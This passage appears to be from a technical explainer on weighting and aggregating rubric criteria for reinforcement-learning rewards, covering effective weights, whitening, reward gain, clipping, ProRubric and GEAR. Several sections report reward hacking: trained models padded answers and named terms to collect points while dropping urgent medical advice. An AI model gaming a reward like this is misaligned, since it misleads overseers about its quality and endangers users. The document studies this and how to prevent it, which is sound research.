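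To test whether the checks detect bad weights, Aich and colleagues moved weight from core criteria to other criteria in the rubrics for 35 tasks. Ordering calibration dropped from 0.19 to −0.52 at the mildest of three levels of shift and hardly changed at the other two. Failure score retention rose at each level, from 0.956 to 0.996. Of 17 other measures of rubric quality, which mostly assess the wording of the criteria, 16 did not change, so proofreading a rubric is unlikely to reveal that its weights are wrong. The test used the same simulated panel to choose the core criteria and to calculate the checks, so it shows that the formulas work as intended but cannot show that the panel's opinion is correct.

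The human-written rubrics retained 0.95 on average, partly because of their length. If all 20 criteria of a rubric are core, at least one has a share of 5% or less, so no choice of weights can bring the retention below 0.95. If a short rubric like the fever example has a high retention, its core criterion needs a larger weight. To lower the retention of a long rubric with many core criteria, the author would have to shorten the list or stop relying on a plain weighted sum.

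## How much each criterion really counts

The two checks above use only the written weights. Once a judge has graded a sample of answers, the author can also measure how much each criterion contributes to the differences between the answers' scores.

### Effective weights

Makers of educational tests faced this problem with exam questions. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, credit two papers by Stanley and Wang, from 1968 and 1970, with the usual definition of an effective weight:

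$$e_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(w_j v_j,\ S)}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

The variance of the total score $S$ measures how much the total varies between answers. The covariance measures how much criterion $j$'s points rise and fall with the total. The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 1, and dividing every score by the points available does not change them.

If the verdicts are independent, a criterion with weight $w_j$ and pass rate $p_j$ contributes $w_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$ to the variance. Suppose that 95% of answers to the feverish infant's parent recommend urgent care, and that each of the other criteria has a pass rate of 50%.

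| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned weight | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Pass rate | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to variance | 1.19 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Assigned share | 42% | 25% | 17% | 17% |
| Effective weight | 22% | 41% | 18% | 18% |

Asking for the temperature therefore accounts for almost twice as much of the variation in scores as recommending urgent care. Even with equal pass rates, the effective weights would still differ from the assigned shares, because the formula squares the weights. If half the answers met criterion A, its effective weight would be 60%.

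At a pass rate of 0.95, A would need 8 points to have an effective weight of 42%. But a low effective weight is not always a reason to raise the assigned weight, because an answer that omits A still loses 5 points, however rare such answers are. Because A's effective weight is 22%, you can tell little from a ranking of models by total score about which of them fail to send the infant to a doctor, so the author should report A's pass rate separately.

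Standardising automatically corrects for unequal variation by dividing each verdict by its standard deviation before applying the weights. Jennifer Brown, an education researcher, cites Wang and Stanley's finding that this comes closest to giving test items equally effective weights. In the fever rubric, standardising would make a point on A count 2.3 times as much as a point on B, enough for A to outweigh the other three criteria together. But a trivial criterion with a pass rate of 95%, such as "writes in full sentences", would get the same boost. The boost also depends on the sample, and A would lose it if only half the answers in a new set recommended urgent care.

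### Calculating effective weights from real verdicts

Verdicts are rarely independent, so the rubric's author should calculate the covariances from actual answers. The four rollouts used earlier to explain GRPO score 5, 7, 12 and 3 points, and the variance of these totals is 11.19. Criterion A contributes 5, 0, 5 and 0 of those points. The covariance between these contributions and the totals is 4.375, so A's effective weight is 4.375/11.19, or 39%. The same calculation gives 12% for B and 25% each for C and D. C is worth fewer points than B but has twice its effective weight, partly because three of the four rollouts meet B and partly because the rollouts that meet C also meet D.

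An effective weight can be negative. Suppose a sample contains only the answer that meets A alone and the answer that meets B, C and D. The answer that meets A has the lower total, so A's effective weight is −250%, and the other three criteria have a combined effective weight of 350%. Paruolo and colleagues object to effective weights for this reason, since a share of the variance cannot be negative.

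They propose the correlation ratio, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905, and call it the main effect. It is the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one variable were held fixed. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is the squared correlation between the verdict and the total. Main effects are never negative, but they do not generally add up to 1. In the sample of four rollouts, they are 27% for A, 9% for B and 68% each for C and D, because the main effects of C and D both include all the variation the two share. When verdicts are independent, main effects equal effective weights. Effective weights are easier to compare with assigned shares, and a negative one is a useful warning that a criterion's score tends to fall as the rest of the total rises.

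### Overlapping criteria

Paruolo and colleagues study composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one index, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index. In their example of overlap, a dean gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administration. All three have the same variance, publications are uncorrelated with the other two, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The main effect is then 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others, so by this measure teaching counts almost three times as much as research despite the equal weights.

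In the fever rubric, the two temperature criteria, B and D, are worth five points together, the same as A. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 and the pass rates stay as in the table above, B and D together have an effective weight of 71%, and A has 16%.

Adjusting the weights cannot always make each criterion count as much as intended. Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including two university league tables, and found that the declared importance of the variables often differed greatly from their main effects. In many cases, because of correlations among the variables, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the declared importance. Rubric writers can also merge or delete criteria, which index makers may not be able to do.

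### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the weights for the overlap. Its method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, needs this because it produces long rubrics. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes criteria. Whenever more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones. The procedure drops proposals that repeat or contradict existing criteria, or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. It stops after a set number of rejections, 15 in the main experiments. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult answer pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

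The filter leaves some overlap. In one published example, a user wants the shortest possible sales email. The final rubric has 30 criteria, most of which reward the email for including something more, and two of them give credit for mentioning better search rankings.

The weights come from the covariance matrix of the verdicts, $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each verdict and the covariance of each pair:

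$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Multiplying the verdicts by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, a step called whitening, turns them into uncorrelated variables with equal variance. The method weights these variables equally, then converts those weights into weights for the original criteria. It needs no labels showing which answers are better.

In the dean's case, whitening gives publications a weight of 39% and the other two criteria 30% each, so all three have an effective weight of one third. This reduces the double counting but does not eliminate it, because teaching and administration together still produce two thirds of the differences. Even when two criteria are almost exact copies, whitening gives the pair 1.4 times the weight of one independent criterion, compared with twice the weight under equal weighting.

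Shen and colleagues justify the formula with an upper bound on the probability that the weighted verdicts favour the wrong answer. The bound falls as this ratio rises:

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Here $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion's verdict points towards the better answer. If $\mu$ were known, the best weights would be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Without labels $\mu$ is unknown, so Shen and colleagues assume it could favour any of the whitened variables equally and choose the weights that do best in the worst case.

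That assumption suits tasks where quality depends on many criteria of similar importance. Shen and colleagues accept that importance weights from a language model can work if one criterion clearly dominates and the model can identify it. The fever rubric is such a case. With independent verdicts and the pass rates above, whitening would give A 43% of the weight and the other criteria 19% each, but only because A's verdicts vary so little. The criterion about full sentences would get the same weight if its verdicts varied as little, as it would with standardising.

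The method also needs enough answers to estimate the covariance matrix. Eight answers cannot yield an invertible matrix for 20 criteria, so the trainer would need more answers or a statistical correction.

### What the correction achieved

Shen and colleagues tested three sets of weights on the rubrics from their procedure. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the better answer. PPE is a collection of about 10,200 human preferences.

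| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 57.4 | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, PPE | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

The criteria themselves account for most of the largest gain. GPT-4o improved by 17.7 points on JudgeBench, and it gained 14.4 of those points with equal weights. Whitening beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points and the language model's weights by about 1 point. A 1-point lead on JudgeBench is only three or four of its 350 pairs and could be due to chance, but the lead on PPE is harder to attribute to chance. A correlation-based method also did well in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

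An experiment that ran the procedure for longer gives better evidence that the gain comes from correcting overlap. Raising the limit from 15 rejected proposals to 20 lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights and from 72.4% to 67.1% with the language model's weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights. One would expect this if the additional criteria mostly repeated earlier ones. However, accuracy with equal weights also rose and fell by a few points at lower limits, so some of the drop may be noise.

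The advantage carried over to training. Shen and colleagues trained two small models with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Trained model and benchmark | Before training | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | 77.9 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, BiGGen Bench | 67.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 71.1 |
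| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 55.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 37.1 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 49.3 |

Whitened weights scored highest in all four rows, 1.5 to 2.5 points above equal weights. The results have no error bars, but the consistent direction makes a small real effect plausible. An author with a short rubric can get a similar benefit by merging criteria whose verdicts tend to occur together.

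### Reward gain

Effective weights measure how much the verdicts vary, whether or not the verdicts are correct. If a judge tossed a coin for criterion D, the pass rate would still be 0.5 and the effective weight 18%, but none of that variation would reflect the quality of the answers.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure how well a judge separates answers that meet a criterion from those that do not. They call this the criterion's reward gain:

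$$g_k = \text{average score if the criterion is met} - \text{average score if it is not}$$

People or a stronger model must first establish which answers meet the criterion. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the rate at which the judge accepts answers that meet the criterion, minus the rate at which it accepts answers that don't. A perfect judge has a gain of 1, and a judge that decides by coin toss has a gain of 0.

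A criterion's influence on the expected score is its weight times its gain. Suppose the judge scores A, a clear recommendation of urgent care, inconsistently. Its average score on A is 0.7 for answers that meet the criterion and 0.3 for those that do not, so the gain is 0.4. If it scores C, advice on fluids, without error, C has a gain of 1.0. Meeting A then adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 points on average, the same as meeting C, which adds 2 × 1.0 = 2. If B and D also have a gain of 1.0, A would need a weight of more than 17.5 points to outweigh the other three criteria combined.

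Fan and colleagues gave their judges one criterion at a time and asked for "Yes" or "No". They calculated the score as the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so a positive score favours "Yes" and its size reflects the judge's confidence. On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, the small judge Mistral-7B had an average gain of 22.0, with a standard deviation of 9.3 across criteria. Some of that spread must be chance, because the team calculated gains separately within each small group of answers to the same prompt.

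### How unequal gains change a ranking

Fan and colleagues split the difference between two answers' scores into three parts. They use equal weights for simplicity. Let $K$ be the number of criteria, $\bar g$ the average gain and $n_i$ the number of criteria that answer $i$ truly meets. Let $y_{ik}$ be 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise. The difference is then

$$R_i - R_j = T_{\text{base}} + T_{\text{gain}} + T_{\text{residual}}$$

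with

$$T_{\text{base}} = \frac{\bar g\,(n_i - n_j)}{K}, \qquad T_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (g_k - \bar g)(y_{ik} - y_{jk}), \qquad T_{\text{residual}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

The base term is the difference that would remain if the judge distinguished met from unmet equally well on every criterion. The gain term is positive if the better answer tends to meet the criteria on which the judge makes this distinction sharply, and negative if the worse answer does. In the residual term, $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far the judge's score for one answer is from its average score for answers with the same true status.

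Suppose that criteria A and B have gains of 0.4 and C and D have gains of 1.0, so the average gain is 0.7. One answer meets A and B, and another meets only C. The base term puts the first answer ahead by 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.175, but the gain term is (−0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = −0.225. Even with no residual, the first answer scores 0.05 lower than the second, despite meeting twice as many criteria.

The experiments show the same pattern. They also include a second dataset, RubricHub-6, with 16 criteria and six answers per prompt, whose labels come from a model's review. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the answer that meets more criteria received the higher score.

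| Judge and dataset | Gain term favours the better answer | Gain term favours the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00 | 86.44 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24 | 75.71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08 | 94.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26 | 89.90 |

A negative gain term reduces the better answer's lead by definition, so some difference is inevitable. The experiment's new finding is the size of the effect, which is much smaller for the stronger judge.

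### Why equal gains made matters worse

Rescaling each criterion so that all the gains are equal made the ordering less accurate when Fan and colleagues tested it for Mistral-7B on PointRubric. The share of groups in the correct order from top to bottom fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. To rescale each criterion, they subtracted the average score of answers that fail it and divided by the gain. They used the correct labels to do this, which a trainer would not normally have.

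Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge's scores for both A and C typically miss their averages by 0.2, dividing A's scores by 0.4 increases its typical error to 0.5, while C's remains 0.2. The rescaling therefore removes the gain term but enlarges the residual term, and the criterion on which the judge is least reliable adds the most noise.

Raising an assigned weight has the same drawback. If criterion A has too little influence because the judge cannot recognise it, giving it more points will also amplify the judge's mistakes. The author should first use a better judge or make the criterion more specific, for instance by listing the phrases that count as urgent.

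### Dual-center clipping

Fan and colleagues' own method, dual-center clipping, limits extreme scores without trying to equalise the gains. It pools the scores for every answer and criterion in a group, then divides them into a low cluster and a high cluster so that the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median is as small as possible. It moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearest median, then averages the scores using the rubric's existing weights.

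The following invented scores for two fever answers, with equal weights, show the effect:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | Mean before clipping | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets A and B | 3 | 2 | −4 | −5 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| Meets C | −3 | −4 | 9 | −4 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

Before clipping, the judge's high confidence about C puts the second answer ahead. The medians of the two clusters are −4 and 3, so clipping lowers the 9 to 3 and raises the −5 to −4. The answer that meets two criteria now wins. But the method can fail in very small groups. If the 9 were a 20, that one score would form the whole upper cluster, and clipping would leave it unchanged. An outlier is less likely to form a cluster by itself in a larger pool.

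The next table compares the methods by the percentage of groups in exactly the right order. A tie between two answers that should differ counts as an error, which explains the poor results for yes-or-no verdicts.

| Judge and dataset | Yes-or-no verdicts | Original scores | Equalised gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 31.41 | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 2.30 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
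| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 62.83 | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 17.17 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Clipping came first in all four settings, but its lead over the best competing method ranged from only 0.24 points, or one group out of 417, to 3.36 points. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B improved the original scores far more, by 9.6 points on PointRubric and 22.1 on RubricHub-6. The lower limit contributed almost nothing. Across all 1,964 test cases, clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 groups correctly, and clipping only the high scores ranked 1,004 correctly.

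Clipping made a larger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On WritingBench, which scores answers from 10 to 100, the model started at 43.32. It reached 45.83 with the original scores, 48.53 with the judge's probabilities and 52.24 with clipping. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.5, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be noise. The experiment did not include yes-or-no verdicts, which rubric rewards usually use, so it cannot show whether clipped scores train a better model than yes-or-no verdicts.

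### What counted as the correct ranking

In the ranking tests above, the correct order depends only on how many criteria each answer meets, so the fever answer with B, C and D ranks above the "emergency department now" answer, three criteria to one. The tests therefore measure how well each method recovers an equally weighted count from a judge's imperfect scores, not whether it preserves the priority of a criterion like A.

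In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues determined the correct order with PointRubric's unequal weights, 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. Combining the judge's scores with the same weights did not consistently work better than using equal weights, though one would expect it to. It produced fewer correctly ordered groups in four of ten combinations of judge and method, more in four, and the same number in two. No change exceeded 1.8 points, so chance could explain much of this mixed result.

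According to Fan and colleagues, a weight of 3 does not give a criterion three times the influence if the judge separates responses poorly on that criterion. They also trained a small network to choose weights from the judge's scores and the type of each criterion. Its weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten combinations, by up to 5.2 points. Training the network required labelled rankings. Because the learned weights compensate for a particular judge, they do not show how important the rubric's author considers each criterion.

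## When adding up criteria gives the wrong answer

Pairwise comparison, fitting and whitening all keep the weighted sum and change the numbers in it to improve it. For some rubrics, no weighted sum can score answers correctly, because the value of meeting one criterion depends on whether the answer meets another.

### What a weighted sum assumes

Under additive aggregation, advice on fluids adds 2 points to an answer whether or not that answer sends the infant to a doctor. This assumes what decision theorists call preferential independence. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa give the standard account in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). A set of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest if your preference between two answers that differ only on that set stays the same whatever verdicts they share on the other criteria. For three or more criteria that vary continuously, a sum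 can reproduce a person's preferences only if every subset of the criteria passes this test. With yes-or-no verdicts, passing the test is still necessary but no longer guarantees that suitable weights exist.

Using the sum as a reward requires the stronger assumption that advice on fluids is worth the same amount in every answer, because GRPO uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

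A case with two criteria is enough to break the sum. Suppose a paediatrician decides that asking for the temperature (B) is useful in an answer that also recommends urgent care (A), because the hospital will want the reading. In an answer that does not recommend urgent care, she gives B no value. For these two criteria the weighted sum is

$$S = w_A v_A + w_B v_B$$

An answer that meets neither criterion scores 0, and one that meets only B scores $w_B$. She wants these to tie, so $w_B$ must be zero. An answer that meets only A scores $w_A$, and one that meets both scores $w_A + w_B$. She wants the second to score higher, so $w_B$ must also be greater than zero, which is impossible. Adding a constant to the scores or rescaling them doesn't help, because the argument uses only the order of the answers.

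A product solves the problem:

$$S = 5 v_A + 3 v_A v_B$$

The term $v_A v_B$ equals 1 only if the answer meets both criteria, so it is the verdict on a new criterion, "recommends urgent care and asks for the temperature". By adding combined criteria like this one, a rubric author can express any rule that scores an answer from yes-or-no verdicts as a weighted sum. But four criteria have 15 possible combinations and 30 criteria have more than a billion, so the author must decide which few dependencies matter.

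### When a larger weight is enough

The fever rubric's original fault is a different problem, compensation. Giving A more than 7 points is enough to stop the answer with B, C and D from winning.

This remedy is impractical for long rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a training rubric for someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total, including 10 for "lists concrete urgent warning signs". That criterion would need more than 223 points to outweigh all the others combined, and only one criterion in a rubric could do that.

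During training, a large weight on A also has no effect unless the rollouts differ on A. Suppose none of four rollouts recommends urgent care, and they earn 0, 3, 4 and 7 points from the other criteria. Their advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, whether A is worth 5 points or 500. The policy learns to give more advice about thermometers and fluids, but it gets no signal from this group to recommend urgent care.

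### What additive rewards did to a medical model

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether compensation damages a trained model. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics that typically have 20 to 30 criteria. Each main setting had three runs with different random seeds. Doubao-mini judged the rollouts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the finished models.

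The team measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under each conversation's own rubric, the figure that most papers report. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which the team kept out of the reward and used only to check the result.

With additive aggregation, the 4B model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 23.8, and most of that drop came early, with the score at 35.9 after 50 steps.

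One test prompt is just "My baby has a fever." The additively trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both of the physicians' criteria as unmet. The first requires a suitably urgent referral that the parent will not miss in a long or indirect answer. The second requires the model either to find out the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency or to cover the likely scenarios.

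Judges that saw no rubric also rated the medical answers worse after training. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to rubrics that leave out important failures. The ProRubric paper, whose method is described below, instead attributes the problem to adding up the criterion scores.

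They looked for the cause in the reward itself, before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
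| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a model can omit its most important advice and still score higher by mentioning one more medical term. Grouping stops the extra term from adding points, but it does little to discourage omitting the advice, because that lowers the score by at most about 2 points under any of the three rewards.

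### How ProRubric groups criteria

ProRubric uses conjunctive aggregation, which gives credit for a group of criteria only when the answer meets all of them. A language model divides the rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and planning tests. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $j$, which for a penalty means avoiding the error. For a group $G$, the verdict and weight are

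$$V_G = \prod_{j \in G} c_j, \qquad W_G = \sum_{j \in G} |w_j|$$

and the reward is the weighted average of the group verdicts:

$$R = \frac{\sum_G W_G V_G}{\sum_G W_G}$$

Grouping changes how much the policy gains from improving on one criterion. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the policy complies with criterion $j$, and assume that the criteria are independent. If $W$ is the total weight of all the groups, an increase in $p_j$ raises the expected reward by that increase multiplied by

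$$\frac{W_G}{W} \prod_{m \in G,\ m \neq j} p_m$$

Suppose that A and B form one group worth 8 points, and C and D form another worth 4. Under the plain sum, asking for the temperature (B) 10 percentage points more often raises the expected score by 0.025. With grouping, it raises the score by 0.007 if the policy recommends urgent care (A) 10% of the time, and by 0.06 if it does so 90% of the time. The policy therefore gains little from asking for the temperature until it reliably recommends urgent care.

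Unfortunately, the same formula applies to A. If the policy asks for the temperature less than 62.5% of the time, improving on A raises the expected score by less than it would under the plain sum. These groups also don't improve the comparison of the two fever answers. The "emergency department now" answer meets A but not B, so it fails their group and scores 0, while the answer that meets B, C and D completes the other group and scores 0.33. No other grouping puts the first answer ahead. If A is in a group by itself, the two answers keep their original scores, and if A shares a group, the answer that meets only A scores 0.

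ProRubric therefore also gives each group a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains. In the fever rubric, A could form one group and B, C and D another, with the clause "fails if the answer does not clearly recommend urgent care". The "emergency department now" answer would then score 0.42 and the other answer 0.

In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description with its failure clause, and the judge returns one verdict on the whole description rather than separate verdicts for the program to multiply. How closely the reward follows the formula therefore depends on the judge reading the description strictly.

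After the team regrouped the car-accident rubric, points in one group can still compensate for points lost in another. The group for recognising an emergency has 59 of the 233 points, and the group for explaining possible causes has 118. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can therefore keep 75% of the credit, which is the failure score retention described earlier. Possible causes count twice as much as recognising the emergency only because the original rubric had more points on that subject. Anyone who groups criteria should set new weights for the groups instead of adding up the old ones.

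### Which changes helped

The ablations for the 4B model separate the effect of aggregation from other explanations. Each row for a trained model averages three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
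| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

For the run with new weights, the team tripled the weight of critical criteria, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave unnecessary tests a negative weight. Appropriateness did not improve. But critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the total. If all the criteria started with equal weights, tripling would have given the critical ones about 38% of the available points, so points from the other criteria could still compensate for missing all of them. The team showed that a moderate change of weights fails, but did not test weights large enough to rule out compensation.

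Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one rating for the whole answer, recovered 10.7. ProRubric's rewritten descriptions and failure clauses added little to either result in medicine, given that its three runs ranged from 34.5 to 39.8.

All the successful variants ask the judge to assess several criteria together instead of adding points for each one. Requiring every criterion in a group to be met does not seem to be what helped, because the version that lets the judge give a group 0, 1, 2 or 3 points did about as well as the version with yes-or-no verdicts. When all the criteria were in a single group, every rollout received the same reward in about two thirds of the rollout groups, so the policy learned nothing from those rollouts.

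Another experiment gives some support to the rival explanation that the rubrics left something out. It added one criterion to every rubric, which told the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the answer to the person asking. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. But the new criterion had between a sixth and a third of the total weight, far more than an ordinary one. It also resembled the physicians' criteria, so the policy was partly trained on what the test measured. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score further, to 43.1, so missing criteria and additive aggregation probably both contribute to the damage.

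### How far the result reaches

Every variant in the table makes the model's answers less appropriate than they were before training. ProRubric still adds up its groups, and its answers are more than three times as long as the untrained model's. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric over the untrained model in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%.

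The main runs had no penalty for drifting away from the original model. Adding one improved the balance between appropriateness and coverage. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A stronger penalty restored the weighted sum's appropriateness to 49.3, but left its coverage less than 2 points above the untrained model's.

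Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, achieved an appropriateness of 66.3 and a coverage of 35.1. Each sample was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six. Rubric scores can therefore be safe for choosing among finished answers even if the same kind of score causes damage when a policy optimises it for hundreds of steps. However, fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

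The pattern also differed between domains. For this comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored each answer on four general criteria, including whether the answer addresses the main request first and avoids unhelpful material. The table shows the change in score from the untrained 4B model.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
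| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In the writing domain, additive training made the answers more appropriate, and the team has no firm explanation. In science, the criteria require substantive work such as deriving a threshold energy, so a model gains nothing by just naming the right terms. The policy still lost appropriateness, apparently because the judge rewarded correct but unrequested material. Grouping the original criteria or using implicit aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points in science, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so rewriting the criteria mattered there. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, and four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

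Language models made all the quality judgments. On HealthBench's physician-labelled data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an F1 of 0.62, slightly below the physicians' average of 0.65. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, but using another model to write them changed appropriateness by less than 2 points. How much additive aggregation lowers scores depends heavily on the judge. With Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge, scores fell only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. With GPT-5.6-luna, they fell 19.3 points, from 33.7 to 14.4, and simple grouping scored slightly higher than ProRubric (22.4 against 20.3). Changing the aggregation therefore helps whichever judge is used, but the best alternative depends on the judge.

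### Dependency graphs

If a rubric's author knows which criteria depend on others, the reward can include those links directly. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called GEAR, in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. Before training, a language model reads each prompt and rubric and marks which criteria depend on others. During training, GEAR reduces the credit for a criterion if the answer fails one it depends on.

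The reduction depends on the type of link. The dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit if the answer fails a weak prerequisite and 20% if it fails a strong one. With an activation link, the dependent criterion applies only if its condition is met, so it keeps no credit otherwise. For example, a penalty for giving medical advice without a caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

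GEAR treats the judge's score $p_j$ for each criterion as a probability and adjusts it:

$$a_j = p_j \prod_{k \to j} \bigl(1 - d_{kj}\,(1 - a_k)\bigr)$$

Here $a_j$ is the adjusted score, the product covers every criterion $k$ on which $j$ depends, and $d_{kj}$ is the fraction of credit that $j$ loses if the answer fails $k$. The reward is the usual weighted sum with $a_j$ in place of the verdict. If A is a strong prerequisite for the rest of the fever rubric, the answer that meets B, C and D but fails A keeps a fifth of its 7 points and scores 0.12, while the "emergency department now" answer still scores 0.42.

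The adjustment is gradual, which helps if the judge's score is uncertain. If the score for A rises from 0.4 to 0.6, GEAR's multiplier for the other criteria rises from 0.52 to 0.68, whereas a hard gate with a cut-off of 0.5 would go from giving them no credit to giving them full credit.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and changed only how they combined the criterion scores. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks, for medicine, writing and law, over three runs.

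| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The gain comes from having the correct links. On 500 HealthBench prompts, Qwen scored 56.7 with the plain sum, 62.9 with the correct graph, and 55.8 when the team rewired the links at random. The team also tried writing each condition into the text of the dependent criterion and adding up the points as usual, much like the combined criterion in the two-criterion proof. Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of GEAR's improvement. This approach needs no new reward formula, so an author with a few known dependencies should try it first.

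Hard gates did worse than the plain sum here, although grouping helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, possibly because hard gates combine separate verdicts, so one error can cancel the credit for several criteria. If a judge recognises a met criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise all of seven met criteria only 48% of the time. ProRubric avoids this compounding of errors by asking the judge for a single verdict on the whole group.

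GEAR also withholds credit that an answer may deserve. When the judge accepted both a criterion and its prerequisite, GEAR kept an average of 27% of the dependent criterion's credit, while hard gates kept 19%. One accepted prerequisite should leave at least half the credit, so much of the loss presumably comes from failed criteria further up the chain of prerequisites. In human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65%.

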